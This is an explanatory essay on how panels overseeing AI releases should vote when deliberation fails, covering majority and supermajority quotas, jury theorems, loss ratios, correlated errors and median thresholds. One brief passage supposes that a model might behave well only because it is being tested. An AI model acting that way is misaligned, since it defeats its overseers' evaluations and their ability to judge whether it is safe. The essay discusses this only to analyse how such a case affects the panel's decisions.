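# How AI overseers should decide when discussion does not produce agreement

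## Why discussion among overseers ends in a vote

Many decisions about the most capable AI systems fall to groups, such as a company board that must approve a release, an expert panel that advises on one, the commissioners of a regulator, or the delegates to a treaty body. Their members are overseers, meaning people or institutions (in some cases other AI models) with a say in whether and how a developer builds or deploys an AI system. Overseers usually discuss a decision first, but they often have to make it before they reach agreement. Two fields of research are relevant to such decisions. Political philosophers who write about deliberative democracy ask what discussion contributes to a decision and when it makes the decision legitimate. Social choice theorists study aggregation, or how to combine many people's opinions into one result, mostly with mathematics. *Democratic Deliberation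 and Social Choice* (List, 2017) finds that the philosophers widely accept that voting alone does not make a democracy, while the formal theorists have paid less attention to discussion than to aggregation.

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model on Friday, and a panel of nine overseers must decide whether to allow it. Under the panel's charter, the model stays in the laboratory unless the panel approves its release. The members read the test results and deliberate for two days, giving reasons and questioning each other's. Some of them change their minds. On Thursday evening, five members favor deploying the model and four favor pausing it.

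They have no consensus, though the word has two meanings. In the strong sense every member supports the decision. In the weak sense no member objects to it, so if the four doubters still preferred a pause but agreed not to stand in the way, the panel would have reached consensus of that weaker sort. (Some bodies also use consensus as the signal that discussion may stop, which is a separate job.)

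Without consensus the panel needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns the members' separate votes, rankings or numbers into one group decision. The simplest kind sets a quota, the number of votes a proposal needs to pass. With a simple majority of all nine members, the quota is five, and the model is released on Friday. With a two-thirds supermajority, the quota is six, and the proposal to deploy fails. A unanimity rule sets the quota at nine, so any one member can block a proposal. When no proposal reaches its quota, the default applies, which here keeps the model in the laboratory. If the charter instead allowed every release unless the panel voted to stop it, the four doubters would have too few votes to stop this one under any of the three quotas, and the model would be released. The default also applies if the members are still talking when Friday ends, so continuing the discussion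 past then has the same effect as voting to pause.

### Cohen's ideal procedure

*Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, by the philosopher Joshua Cohen (1989), gives an influential account of how such a discussion should go. Cohen argues that a collective decision is democratically legitimate if and only if free and equal people could have agreed to it based on reasons. He develops this principle into an ideal procedure with four features.

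- The deliberation is free. Participants regard only its results and its preconditions as binding on them, and they take the fact that it led to a decision as sufficient reason to act on that decision.
- It is reasoned. Anyone who makes, defends or criticises a proposal must state reasons, and expects those reasons, and not anyone's power, to settle the proposal's fate.
- The participants are equal. The rules draw no distinctions between them, each has an equal voice in the decision, and the existing distribution of power and resources does not shape anyone's chance to contribute.
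- The deliberation aims at a rationally motivated consensus, which means finding reasons that persuade everyone who intends to act on the result.

Cohen expects that having to give reasons will change people. A panel member cannot win over eight colleagues by saying what she wants. She has to find reasons they could accept, and the habit of doing so makes her more likely to state her views sincerely and less likely to distort them for advantage. If she finds no persuasive reasons for a proposal, the desire behind it tends to weaken. Cohen's example is the wish to be as rich as possible. Nobody can offer that wish as a reason in public, so it may turn into a wish for a level of wealth that others find acceptable.

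No real panel meets these conditions. The nine work to a deadline the developer chose, and any member with access to the developer's internal data has an advantage in argument. In a later text quoted in Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), Cohen acknowledges that he assumes away inequalities of power in his ideal procedure. He is also writing about citizens who set the terms of their own association, whereas the nine decide for many people outside the panel. His account of legitimacy therefore applies to them only in part, but they can still use his account of how a discussion ends, because it requires only that people reason together and may fail to agree.

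Cohen makes consensus the aim of deliberation but concedes that people may not reach it. Even under ideal conditions, nobody can promise reasons that persuade everyone, and without them deliberation "concludes with voting, subject to some form of majority rule". He insists that such a vote still differs from a poll of people who never talked. He says that people who have searched for reasons acceptable to all will probably vote differently from people who have not, and that the institutional consequences will probably differ too, but he offers no evidence for either claim.

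This passage defends voting as a proper way to end deliberation, but it offers little support for majority rule in particular. "Some form of" leaves open whether a majority means five of the nine members or more than half of those voting, in which case four votes would be enough if two members abstained. Cohen also gives no reason there for preferring a majority to two thirds. His demand for an equal voice rules out double votes for the developer's appointees, but a two-thirds quota also counts every member's vote equally. Kenneth May's theorem of 1952 provided a formal argument for simple majority between two options, but Cohen does not use it.

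Cohen mentions majority rule again in his answer to the political scientist William Riker, but only as an example of the rule a deliberative institution needs when consensus fails. Riker had argued that majority rule is unstable. A chain of majority votes can generally lead from any proposal to any other, so the outcome reflects the institution's particular constraints rather than what people want, and popular self-government becomes an incoherent ideal. Cohen replies that Riker treats preferences as if they existed before the institutions in which people form and express them. On the deliberative view, the preferences that count are those people can voice in free deliberation, and once discussion has shaped them, the instability may no longer be severe enough to make the ideal incoherent. This reply has some force as a defence of self-government, but it gives the panel no reason to choose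 five votes over six.

### Elster's objections to the hope of unanimity

Three years before Cohen's essay, the social theorist Jon Elster asked in *The Market and the Forum* (1986) how far discussion could make voting unnecessary. He first rejects voting without discussion, which for the panel would mean skipping the two days of talk and voting on the first morning. People sometimes vote against their beliefs to get a better group outcome (strategic voting), so their votes may not show what they want. What they want may also be a poor guide, because people can stop wanting what they can't get. Elster's example is the fox who decides that the grapes out of his reach are sour, and an overseer who has stopped wanting longer tests because developers never grant them is in much the same position. *Deliberation and Voting Rules* reports the view of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet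 that discussion is necessary before a vote to clarify individual interests and put together a coherent agenda.

Elster then considers a view he attributes, in stylised form, to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. On this view, public debate forces people to argue in terms of the common good, and people who keep arguing that way eventually come to mean it. Rational discussion would then tend to end in unanimity, and the group would need no aggregation rule. Elster largely sympathises with this view and raises seven objections to find where the theory needs strengthening.

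The objection about time matters most. Discussion always runs under a time limit, which is often tighter for more important issues, so unanimity will be rare, and without it the group needs some way to aggregate opinions. Elster concludes that changing people's preferences through discussion can supplement aggregation but never replace it. His argument requires only that the nine still disagree on Friday, when they must decide. They could all be unselfish and reasonable, and might agree given more time. His remark that important issues leave less time is weaker. He gives no evidence for it, and the panel faces a Friday deadline only because a developer chose it. A group can sometimes move its deadline, but it then needs a rule for deciding whether to do so, and the nine may well disagree about that too.

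Even without a deadline, Elster thinks, people might not agree, because they can differ legitimately and permanently about what the common good is, and there may be more than one ultimate value. He does not develop the point, since the shortage of time already makes a vote necessary, but it matters to overseers because it affects what a delay could achieve. If the four doubters want to know whether the model's safeguards hold against a determined attacker, another month of tests might persuade them to join the five, or the five to join them. But if they hold that no commercial benefit justifies even a small risk of mass death, and the tests cannot exclude that risk, the extra month will not change their minds.

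Elster also argues that a little discussion can be worse than none if it turns some members towards the common good and leaves others as they were. The panel could have arrived at its five-to-four split this way. Suppose two members favour release whatever the evidence, because their standing depends on the developer, and two favour a pause whatever the evidence, because they dislike the developer. The other five judge on the merits and divide three to two for a pause. A vote before any discussion would have gone five to four for a pause, in line with the majority of the impartial members. Discussion then persuades the developer's two opponents, and nobody else, to judge on the merits, and one of them concludes that the model is safe. The impartial members, now seven, still favour a pause by four to three, but the full panel votes five to four for release, because the developer's two supporters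 no longer have two committed opponents to offset their votes.

Elster and Cohen disagree here, although Cohen describes their conceptions as parallel. Cohen wants institutions to mirror the ideal procedure as far as possible. Elster calls the assumption behind that sort of advice a fallacy. He draws on the theory of the second best from economics, according to which a group that cannot satisfy every condition of an optimum may be better off, worse off or no different if it satisfies more of them. He has shown that a panel cannot take the benefit of partial deliberation for granted, though not that such deliberation usually does harm. He has also shown that how the members run the discussion matters as much as whether they hold one.

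Unanimity would not prove that the discussion had gone well either. Elster would have more confidence in a democratic decision with a minority against it than in a unanimous one. His concern is that people's real preferences may change because they see which way the majority is going. A secret ballot would let members express doubts they had hidden, but it would not prevent this change. The majority might even consist of conformists who would each have dissented if there had been a minority to join. A vote of nine to nothing for release could then rest on the judgement of the two or three members who spoke first. Clear evidence also produces unanimity. To tell the cases apart, one would have to know what the members thought before they heard each other, which a count of final votes does not record.

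A similar worry applies to mistakes. When people judge alone, their random errors may partly cancel, but group-think, as the psychologist Irving Janis called it, pushes everyone's errors in the same direction. Elster argues from this that institutions should be designed carefully, and says explicitly that he is not arguing against public discussion.

### Whether theorists of deliberation pass over the vote

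In 1998 Elster classified the ways a divided group can reach a decision as arguing, bargaining and voting. On the panel, arguing means giving reasons that bear on whether to release the model. Bargaining means trading promises and threats. The four doubters might accept the release in return for a smaller first group of users, or threaten to resign in public. Voting means counting the members on each side. Elster had observed in 1986 that someone who is arguing cannot say she wants something simply because it is good for her. She can ask for it in a bargain, though, and how much she gets depends partly on the quota. If five members need only five votes, they can ignore the other four, but if they need six, they must win over one of the four.

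In the same year, the political scientist Adam Przeworski complained that theorists of deliberation "wish away the vulgar fact that under democracy deliberation ends in voting". Saward (2000) quotes the remark in *Less than meets the eye* and thinks it forgivable, given how muted the theorists' concessions on this point are. Cohen says explicitly that deliberation may end in a vote, so the charge is literally false of him. But it is fair to complain that he devotes pages to the discussion and only a sentence or two to the vote, which determines the outcome in a group split five to four.

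Saward, who favours direct democracy, also asks whether a decision can be democratically legitimate without a fair popular vote. Theorists who answer no undercut their claim that deliberation produces legitimacy, and those who answer yes put their democratic credentials in doubt. This dilemma concerns whole states, and an expert panel on AI may have no popular vote behind it. But Saward's more modest conclusion, that deliberation is one part of a larger procedure that must also include some counting of votes, fits the panel well.

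Habermas, whose theory Elster was criticizing, does accept majority decisions, but as pauses in a discussion that continues afterwards. The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century German writer Julius Fröbel. According to Almeida and Costa's *System of Social Policy in Julius Fröbel*, Fröbel interpreted majority decision as conditional consent, and his conception served as a basis for Habermas's theory of democracy. On this reading, the four who lose on Friday accept the release for now without admitting that they were wrong, and may reopen the question when they have better arguments. That suits decisions that a later vote can undo. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own machines, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) it has published for download. If the panel approves that kind of publication, the minority can change very little by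 continuing to argue.

The political theorist Jane Mansbridge questions the idea that a vote marks a failure of deliberation. In *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation*, she proposes to judge a discussion by how well it helps a group forge a common good and how well it clarifies the conflicts within the group. Those conflicts then call for negotiation or an aggregative method such as majority rule. She adds that decisions based on well-understood interests last longer and serve the group better. In 2010, she and several co-authors argued that voting complements deliberation, though it is not itself deliberative, and that people can and should give one another reasons for using it. By Mansbridge's standard for discussion, two days of talks that end in a five-to-four vote may have gone well, provided that the members now know what divides them.

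### Disagreement about facts, values and interests

When discussion doesn't produce agreement, Cohen would have the panel decide by "some form of majority rule" and Elster by "a social choice mechanism". Neither says which rule to use, and if the panel splits five to four, the release depends on which rule it uses. To choose a rule sensibly, the panel has to start from what its members disagree about.

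The overseers may disagree about facts, such as whether the safeguards will hold or whether the model can help an amateur do something that only experts could do before. These questions have answers even if no one on the panel knows them, and more testing may reveal them. A vote then pools nine imperfect estimates, and we can judge any voting rule by how often it would get the answer right.

Overseers may disagree about values, such as how grave a harm is, who may impose a risk on whom, and how many times worse it is to deploy an unsafe system than to pause a safe one (the loss ratio). Some philosophers would say these questions have right answers, but no test can reveal them, so the panel cannot choose a decision rule by how often it has been right. The members can still ask whether the rule is fair to them and to the people the decision affects.

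Overseers may also disagree because their interests conflict. If one member's employer earns money from the release and another's would bear the cost of an accident, the two members could accept the same evidence and principles and still want different things. The group might then negotiate, compensate the losers, or ask a member with a stake not to vote.

A ballot does not show which of these lies behind it. If the harm of pausing a safe model counts as 1, the loss ratio is the harm of deploying an unsafe one. Suppose one member puts the chance that the model is unsafe at 10 per cent and the loss ratio at 5. Her expected loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 from deploying and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from pausing, so she votes to deploy. A second member accepts the 10 per cent but sets the ratio at 50. His expected loss is 5 from deploying and 0.9 from pausing, so he votes to pause. A third member accepts the ratio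 of 5 but puts the chance at 50 per cent. Her expected loss is 2.5 from deploying and 0.5 from pausing, so she also votes to pause. Tests that lowered the third member's estimate to 10 per cent would change her vote but not the second member's, because his estimate is already 10 per cent.

Interests are harder to detect, because people seldom appeal to them openly. Elster points out that there are usually many ways to promote the common good, and that each brings an extra benefit to some particular group. Members of that group are then prone to adopt a causal theory in which their favoured arrangement is the only way to promote it. His example is the economic theories behind the early Reagan administration, whose proponents he suspects of wishful thinking rather than insincerity. A developer's appointee on the panel might argue that only a quick release will keep more careless rivals from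 taking the lead. He may believe this, and he may be right, but he also stands to gain from a quick release. If the other eight members treat his argument purely as a claim about facts, and give his estimate the same weight as their own, his interest will influence the result as though it were evidence.

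## How many votes a deploy-or-pause decision needs

Two theorems support a simple majority, which is five votes on this panel, when the two options and the two possible mistakes deserve the same treatment. May's theorem concerns the rule's fairness, and Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, concerns how often the rule gives the right answer. Decisions about releasing an AI system often don't meet that condition, but many groups in the panel's position would set the quota at five without much thought, because a simple majority is what people usually mean by a fair vote.

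### May's theorem

May asked which rules for choosing between two options have four properties that seem hard to reject. List names all four, and *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule* (Horan, Osborne and Sanver, 2019) defines the last three precisely.

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: the result depends on how many members vote each way, whoever they are.
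- Neutrality: the names of the options make no difference, so if every member switched sides, the result would switch too.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is winning or tied and one member switches to it, that option wins outright.

May proved that simple majority rule, with a tie when the votes are equal, is the only rule that has all four.

Positive responsiveness rules out ignoring the votes. *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Landemore 2009) repeats the philosopher David Estlund's question of why a group that uses majority rule mainly for its fairness should not just flip a coin. A coin flip treats the members alike and the options alike, but it fails positive responsiveness because no vote affects the result.

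A quota of six votes for release, with a pause otherwise, passes three of the four tests. It always gives a result, it counts every member's vote equally, and an extra vote for release never turns a release into a pause. It fails neutrality because release needs six votes and a pause needs four. So May's theorem is a reason to prefer a quota of five to six only if the panel already has a reason to treat release and pause alike.

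A neutral voting rule, which favours no option in advance, makes sense when the panel is choosing between two candidates for its chair. Deploying and pausing, however, have different consequences if the panel is wrong. If it pauses a safe model, users wait and the developer loses money. If it releases an unsafe one, people may be hurt, and the panel may be unable to take the model back. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* argues, in defence of supermajorities, that breaking neutrality shows only that a rule privileges one decision and that somebody must justify the privilege. That seems right, so the panel has to consider the harm each mistake could do.

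### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem applies when one option is correct regardless of what the group decides. Suppose the model either is or is not safe enough to release, and the nine overseers are trying to find out which. The theorem has two conditions. Competence requires that every member has the same chance of being right, and that this chance is greater than one half. Independence requires that each member's chance of being right is the same whether or not another member is right. If both conditions hold, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches certainty.

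If each member is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote among three members is right 78 per cent of the time, and among nine about 90 per cent. The last figure is the sum of the chances that exactly five, six, seven, eight or nine members are right (0.172 + 0.267 + 0.267 + 0.156 + 0.040). The 70 per cent is assumed for simplicity and does not come from a real panel. The theorem works in reverse when members are right less than half the time. If each were right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote among nine would be right just 27 per cent of the time.

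The 90 per cent is the chance that the majority is right before anyone has counted the votes. If the model was as likely to be safe as unsafe to begin with, a majority known to be five to four is right only 70 per cent of the time, the same as one member deciding alone, because four votes on each side cancel out. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2002) discusses the general result, which also goes back to Condorcet, that the chance a majority is right depends on each member's competence and the margin in votes. The size of the group and the percentage in favour make no difference, so a vote of 51 to 50 is also no better than one member's opinion. Waldron, a legal philosopher writing about courts, similarly finds that arguments from accuracy do little to justify the bare majorities by which the United States Supreme Court, also a body of nine, decides cases.

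Even 90 per cent accuracy is the wrong measure if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. A majority that is right nine times in ten releases about one in ten unsafe models and holds back about one in ten safe ones. Condorcet's theorem in its simplest form gives both mistakes equal weight, because it deals only with how often the group is right.

### The quota when one error is worse

To do better, the panel needs three numbers. The first is the members' accuracy, p, which is 0.7 here. The second is the odds that the model is safe before anyone votes, perhaps based on the record of similar models. Suppose these prior odds are 4 to 1, an 80 per cent chance. The third is the loss ratio, L.

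Suppose that k of the n members vote for release. If the model is safe, each of those votes is a correct judgement, which has probability p. If it is unsafe, each is a mistake, which has probability 1 − p. A vote for release therefore multiplies the odds that the model is safe by p/(1 − p), or 7/3 in the example, and a vote for a pause divides them by the same amount. There are k votes of one kind and n − k of the other, so after they cancel, 2k − n remain. As before, the expected loss is L times the chance that the model is unsafe for deploying, and the chance that it is safe for pausing. Deploying is better when the odds of safety, after the vote, are greater than L:

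prior odds × (p/(1 − p))^(2k − n) > L

The quota is the smallest k that satisfies this inequality, which is a special case of a theorem in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984). The paper proves that if the members are equally skilled, then of all the rules for turning yes and no votes into a decision, the one with the highest expected benefit is always a quota. The inequality gives the following results for the nine-member panel.

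| Votes for release | Odds that the model is safe | Chance that it is unsafe | Loss ratios for which this is the right quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 to 1 | 37% | 0.3 to 1.7 |
| 5 | 9.3 to 1 | 9.7% | 1.7 to 9.3 |
| 6 | 51 to 1 | 1.9% | 9.3 to 51 |
| 7 | 277 to 1 | 0.36% | 51 to 277 |
| 8 | 1,506 to 1 | 0.07% | 277 to 1,506 |
| 9 | 8,201 to 1 | 0.01% | 1,506 to 8,201 |

If the two errors are equally bad (L = 1), a minority of four votes is enough to release the model, because the panel started out thinking the model was probably safe and a one-vote margin against release is too little evidence to overturn that. A simple majority is the right rule for loss ratios between about 1.7 and 9.3, so an error that is somewhat worse than the other does not by itself call for a supermajority. The quota rises to six at L = 20, where the five-to-four vote fails, and to seven at L = 200. Unanimity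 is right only for ratios between about 1,500 and 8,200. Above that, even nine votes for release would leave too much risk. For this last case, Nitzan and Paroush advise deciding without consulting anyone. Such a panel needs better tests or better judges before another vote would be worth holding.

By this reasoning, the two overseers who agreed on the evidence but set the loss ratio at 5 and 50 should also disagree about the quota. The one who chose 5 should want a quota of five votes, and the one who chose 50 should want six. A ratio of 51 would raise the quota to seven.

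A quota that is too low or too high raises the expected loss. With L = 20 and a quota of five, the panel holds back 9.9 per cent of safe models and releases 9.9 per cent of unsafe ones, for an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.099 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.099 × 20, or about 0.47. With a quota of six, it holds back 27 per cent of safe models but releases only 2.5 per cent of unsafe ones, and the loss falls to 0.32. With a quota of seven, it holds back 54 per cent of safe models and releases 0.4 per cent of unsafe ones, and the loss rises to 0.45, almost as high as with five. The seventh vote reduces the risk of releasing an unsafe model, but at this loss ratio the added delay outweighs the added safety.

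These quotas are all sensitive to the inputs. With L at 20, the quota rises to seven if the members are right 60 per cent of the time, and falls to five if they are right 90 per cent of the time, because each vote is then much stronger evidence. Prior odds of 1 to 1 give a quota of seven, and prior odds of 19 to 1 give five. I don't expect any real panel to know its p to within ten percentage points, and people will argue about the prior as much as about the model. The formula still shows what someone who insists on seven votes, or on five, must believe about these inputs.

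The right quota also depends on which question the members are answering. The calculation holds if each member votes for release when the evidence points towards safety, and members are equally good at recognising safe and unsafe models. If they are lenient, and judge 90 per cent of safe models correctly but only 50 per cent of unsafe ones, they still average 70 per cent. But at L = 20 the quota is now eight, because a lenient member's vote for release is weak evidence of safety. If they are cautious, and judge 50 per cent of safe models and 90 per cent of unsafe ones correctly, four votes are enough. Overseers who each demand near-certainty before voting for release are cautious in this sense. If their panel also sets a quota of six because releasing an unsafe model would be so harmful, it counts that harm twice. It could avoid this by asking members to vote on whether the model is safe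 and accounting for the loss ratio only in the quota.

### Members who differ in skill

Some members will be better judges than others. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives the example of five people who judge independently, two of them right 90 per cent of the time and three right 60 per cent. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7 per cent of the time, which is worse than letting one of the best two decide alone. The best rule follows the two stronger members when they agree and lets the other three break the tie when they don't, and it is right 92.7 per cent of the time.

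That rule is a weighted vote. If the prior odds are equal and both kinds of error are equally bad, each member's vote should be weighted in proportion to ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the member is right. This comes to 2.20 for someone who is right 90 per cent of the time, 0.85 at 70 per cent, 0.41 at 60 per cent and zero at 50 per cent. The weight depends only on the member's own accuracy, not on who else is in the group. Nitzan and Paroush show that when the errors or the prior odds are unequal, the weights stay the same and only the threshold changes.

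Suppose one of the nine overseers is an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time, and the other eight are each right 70 per cent of the time. With prior odds of 4 to 1 and L = 20, the weight for release must exceed the weight against by ln(20/4), or 1.61. Five votes are enough if the expert's is one of them, because the other eight overseers split evenly and cancel out, and her vote's weight of 2.20 exceeds the threshold. If she votes against release, seven of the other eight must vote for it.

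These weights violate May's anonymity condition, just as a supermajority violates his neutrality condition, and they are risky if the panel misjudges how accurate its members are. At L = 20, if the expert is right 90 per cent of the time, the weighted rule has an expected loss of 0.18, against 0.24 for a plain quota of six. If she is no better than the others, the weighted rule's expected loss is 0.45, against 0.32 for the plain quota. Using the weights therefore adds 0.13 to the expected loss if the panel is wrong about her, about twice the 0.06 it saves if the panel is right.

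Shapley and Grofman suggest estimating members' accuracy from their track records or, without those, from their ratings of each other. Track records will be limited because, if the panel pauses a model and the developer shelves it, nobody may ever learn whether the model was safe. Members' ratings of each other may mostly reflect confidence or seniority. A panel without good records therefore has a fair case for equal votes, even if its members plainly differ in skill.

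### Members who make the same mistakes

So far we have assumed that members' errors are independent, but on a real panel they won't be. A secret ballot stops members from copying each other, but it does not make their votes independent in the sense the theorem needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, votes have common causes, such as shared evidence and ways of thinking, which usually make people right or wrong together. All nine overseers read the same test results, so if the model behaved well only because it was being tested, the results will mislead all of them.

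Suppose the shared evidence is misleading in one case out of ten. Each member is right 75 per cent of the time when the evidence is sound and 25 per cent of the time when it is misleading, which still averages 70 per cent (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25). A majority vote of the nine members is then right 86 per cent of the time, a seemingly small drop from the 90 per cent it would reach if their errors were independent.

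The effect on large margins is far greater. Nine votes for release raised the odds of safety from 4 to 1 to about 8,200 to 1 when errors were independent, but they raise them only to 36 to 1 when the evidence is shared. A unanimous vote can now mean either that the model is safe and the evidence sound, or that the model is unsafe and the evidence misleading, and sound evidence is only nine times as common as misleading evidence. The vote can therefore multiply the prior odds by at most nine, however many members read the same results. The quota is still six at L = 20, but at L = 200, where seven independent votes were enough, even a unanimous vote is not. Raising the quota from seven to nine also barely improves the odds, since seven votes already give about 35 to 1.

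Two days of discussion have a mixed effect for the same reason. Members who pool what they know judge better, but they also come to rely on the same information. Suppose the nine members judged independently before talking, each being right 65 per cent of the time, and that after talking they match the example above. Discussion has then raised the majority's accuracy from 83 to 86 per cent, but the odds of safety after a unanimous vote for release are now 36 to 1, down from about 1,050 to 1. The panel would do well to have members record a judgement both before and after the discussion.

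AI overseers could have this problem in an extreme form. Nine copies of one model that always give the same answer amount to a single vote, so at L = 20 even a unanimous vote would leave the odds at 9.3 to 1, too low for release. Shapley and Grofman propose grouping members who tend to make the same errors into blocs and treating each bloc's verdict as one member's vote. If the panel had three copies each of three unrelated models, a quota of six would let two models outvote the third, and the odds would again be 9.3 to 1. Release would require all three models to agree, which would raise the odds to 51 to 1. In practice, it is hard to know which models are unrelated, since developers may train different models on much of the same data.

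Agreement can even be a bad sign. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which, and each of the other two is usually right. If all three agree, they must all be wrong. Real panels are seldom like this, but a panel whose charter required a committed opponent of every release would have reason to be puzzled by a 9–0 vote for release.

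### When one member can decide alone

A unanimity rule lets any one overseer block a release. If nine overseers judge independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time, all nine recognise a safe model as safe only 4 per cent of the time, so the rule holds back 96 per cent of safe models. At L = 20 its expected loss is 0.77, compared with 0.80 for never releasing any model.

Under the opposite rule, any one member can release the model, and an unsafe model gets out 96 per cent of the time because at least one of the nine mistakes it for a safe one. No charter would set this rule on purpose, but the same situation arises wherever several parties can each act alone, for instance if nine laboratories hold the same dangerous model and any of them could publish it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Even if all nine are well-meaning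 and competent, the model gets out if the most optimistic of them misjudges it. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, an unsafe model still gets out 61 per cent of the time.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people in this position should hold back from acting on their own judgement alone. The arithmetic supports them. If one laboratory favours publication and learns that the other eight, equally competent and independent, are against it, the odds that the model is safe are about 1 to 94. Its own confidence should count for very little against that. The same argument applies to a lone overseer with a veto. If eight colleagues favour release and she does not, the odds of safety are still about 1,500 to 1, so she should block the release only if she thinks the loss ratio is higher than that. (Whether members with a veto would therefore vote against their own reading of the evidence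 is a question about strategic voting, which belongs with the effects of the rule on discussion.)

The calculation treats a lone objector's vote as one more 70 per cent judgement, but she may have found a specific flaw that the other eight missed. She should show it to them, and if the flaw is real, others will probably join her. A veto is easier to justify when she can't share what she knows, because it is secret or the deadline is an hour away.

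### Whether a supermajority unfairly protects the status quo

In *Counting the Many*, the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg objects to supermajority rules in general. According to an endorsement by the political scientist John McCormick on the publisher's page, she concludes that no justification for these rules is compatible with democratic principles. The central complaint is that they favour the status quo. If release needs six votes, four members who want to keep things as they are defeat five who want a change, and the five can fairly ask why their judgement should count for less.

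Goodin and List (2006), in *Special majorities rationalized*, point out that the complaint applies only to asymmetrical rules, which require more votes for one option than for the other. A group could instead require six votes for either option and so favour neither. But such a rule often gives no verdict, and it would give none here, where the vote is five to four. The model would then stay in the laboratory on Friday by default, so the four who voted to pause would still get the outcome they wanted.

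The better answer to Schwartzberg is that the two errors are not equally bad. If releasing an unsafe model is 20 times worse than pausing a safe one, the five have not shown that release is worth the risk, even if everyone's judgement is equally good. Their votes raise the chance that the model is safe to about 90 per cent, but release at that loss ratio requires more than 95 per cent. The quota of six does not rank anyone's judgement above anyone else's, since it would be the same if the four and the five swapped sides.

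But this answer justifies favouring the less dangerous option, which is the status quo only some of the time. Suppose the panel approved the model last year, the public is using it, and new tests have raised doubts. If the same accuracy, prior odds and loss ratio apply, the model should stay in use only if at least six members support it, so four votes should be enough to withdraw it. A charter that required six votes for any change would keep the model running with five members against it. Schwartzberg's objection is correct about a rule like that. (Withdrawal can itself do harm if hospitals or power companies have come to depend on the model, and the panel would then have to work out a new loss ratio.)

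The calculation also assumes a single loss ratio, and the nine may not agree on one. Someone who puts it at 5 can accept the calculation and still find a quota of six unfair, because six is the right number only for people who fear an unsafe release more than he does.

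## How to combine different proposals for a safety threshold

Members who set different loss ratios could disagree about every release. To avoid this, the panel may try to settle the matter once by agreeing on a threshold, which is the highest yearly probability of a catastrophe it will accept from a deployed model. A threshold expresses much the same judgement as a loss ratio. By the expected-loss calculation above, someone who accepts a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 a year is treating a catastrophe as about 10,000 times as bad as going without a harmless model for that year.

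Suppose the nine members propose 10⁻⁶ (one in a million), 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³, 10⁻³, 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ (one in ten). No number has more than two supporters, so the panel cannot adopt a majority choice and has to combine the proposals.

### Two means and a median

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the nine numbers divided by nine. The geometric mean is the ninth root of their product, which is the same as averaging the exponents (−33/9, or about −3.67). The median is the fifth number when the nine are sorted. Suppose the member who proposed 10⁻¹ exaggerates and writes down 1, a threshold that would permit even a catastrophe that is certain to happen.

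| Method | Sincere proposals | After the exaggeration | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 1.1 × 10⁻¹ | 9 times |
| Geometric mean | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 times |
| Median | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | none |

The arithmetic mean gives an odd result even when everyone is sincere. It is higher than eight of the nine proposals because the largest accounts for 89 per cent of the total. If the most cautious member changed her proposal from one in a million to zero, the mean would fall by only about one part in 100,000. But the most permissive member can get the threshold he wants by proposing 0.89.

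The geometric mean gives every tenfold difference the same weight, which suits proposals that span five orders of magnitude. But cautious members can manipulate it by exaggerating, because they can propose a number as small as they like, whereas permissive members cannot go above a probability of 1. The most cautious member can get the 10⁻⁶ threshold she prefers by proposing 10⁻²⁷. If she proposes zero, the threshold becomes zero and the panel can never approve anything. Even with a minimum proposal of 10⁻⁹, she could cut the threshold by about half.

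### Why nobody gains by exaggerating under the median

The median of the members' favourite thresholds also wins every head-to-head majority vote, provided that the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each member likes a threshold less the further it lies to either side of her favourite. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, traces this result to the economist Duncan Black, who showed it in 1948.

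On the panel, 10⁻⁴ would win a vote against 10⁻³ because the five members who proposed 10⁻⁴ or less all prefer it. It would also beat 10⁻⁵, with the support of the six members who proposed 10⁻⁴ or more. The five members who reject 10⁻³ would also prefer 10⁻⁴ to the geometric mean of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, so if the panel adopted the geometric mean, a majority could vote to replace it.

A member can move the median only by writing a number on the other side of it, which moves it away from what she wants. If one of the members who favour 10⁻⁵ writes 10⁻⁹ instead, the fifth number is still 10⁻⁴. If she writes 10⁻³, the fifth number becomes 10⁻³, which she likes even less. So she can do no better than write her true favourite, and she doesn't need to guess what the others will write. Groups can't do better either. If all four members who want more than 10⁻⁴ agree to write 1, the median is still 10⁻⁴ because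 the other five wrote 10⁻⁴ or less. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) notes that with single-peaked preferences, any rule that resists manipulation by one voter also resists manipulation by groups.

In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980), the economist Hervé Moulin proved that few other rules share this property. He considered rules in which each member submits only a favourite threshold, and required that the rule treat all members alike, never reward a false ballot, and be efficient, meaning that it never picks a threshold when every member would prefer some other. Every such rule takes the median of the members' ballots and some fixed ballots, with fewer fixed ballots than members. The plain median is one of these rules, but the false proposals above show that neither kind of mean is.

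### Fixed votes that favour caution

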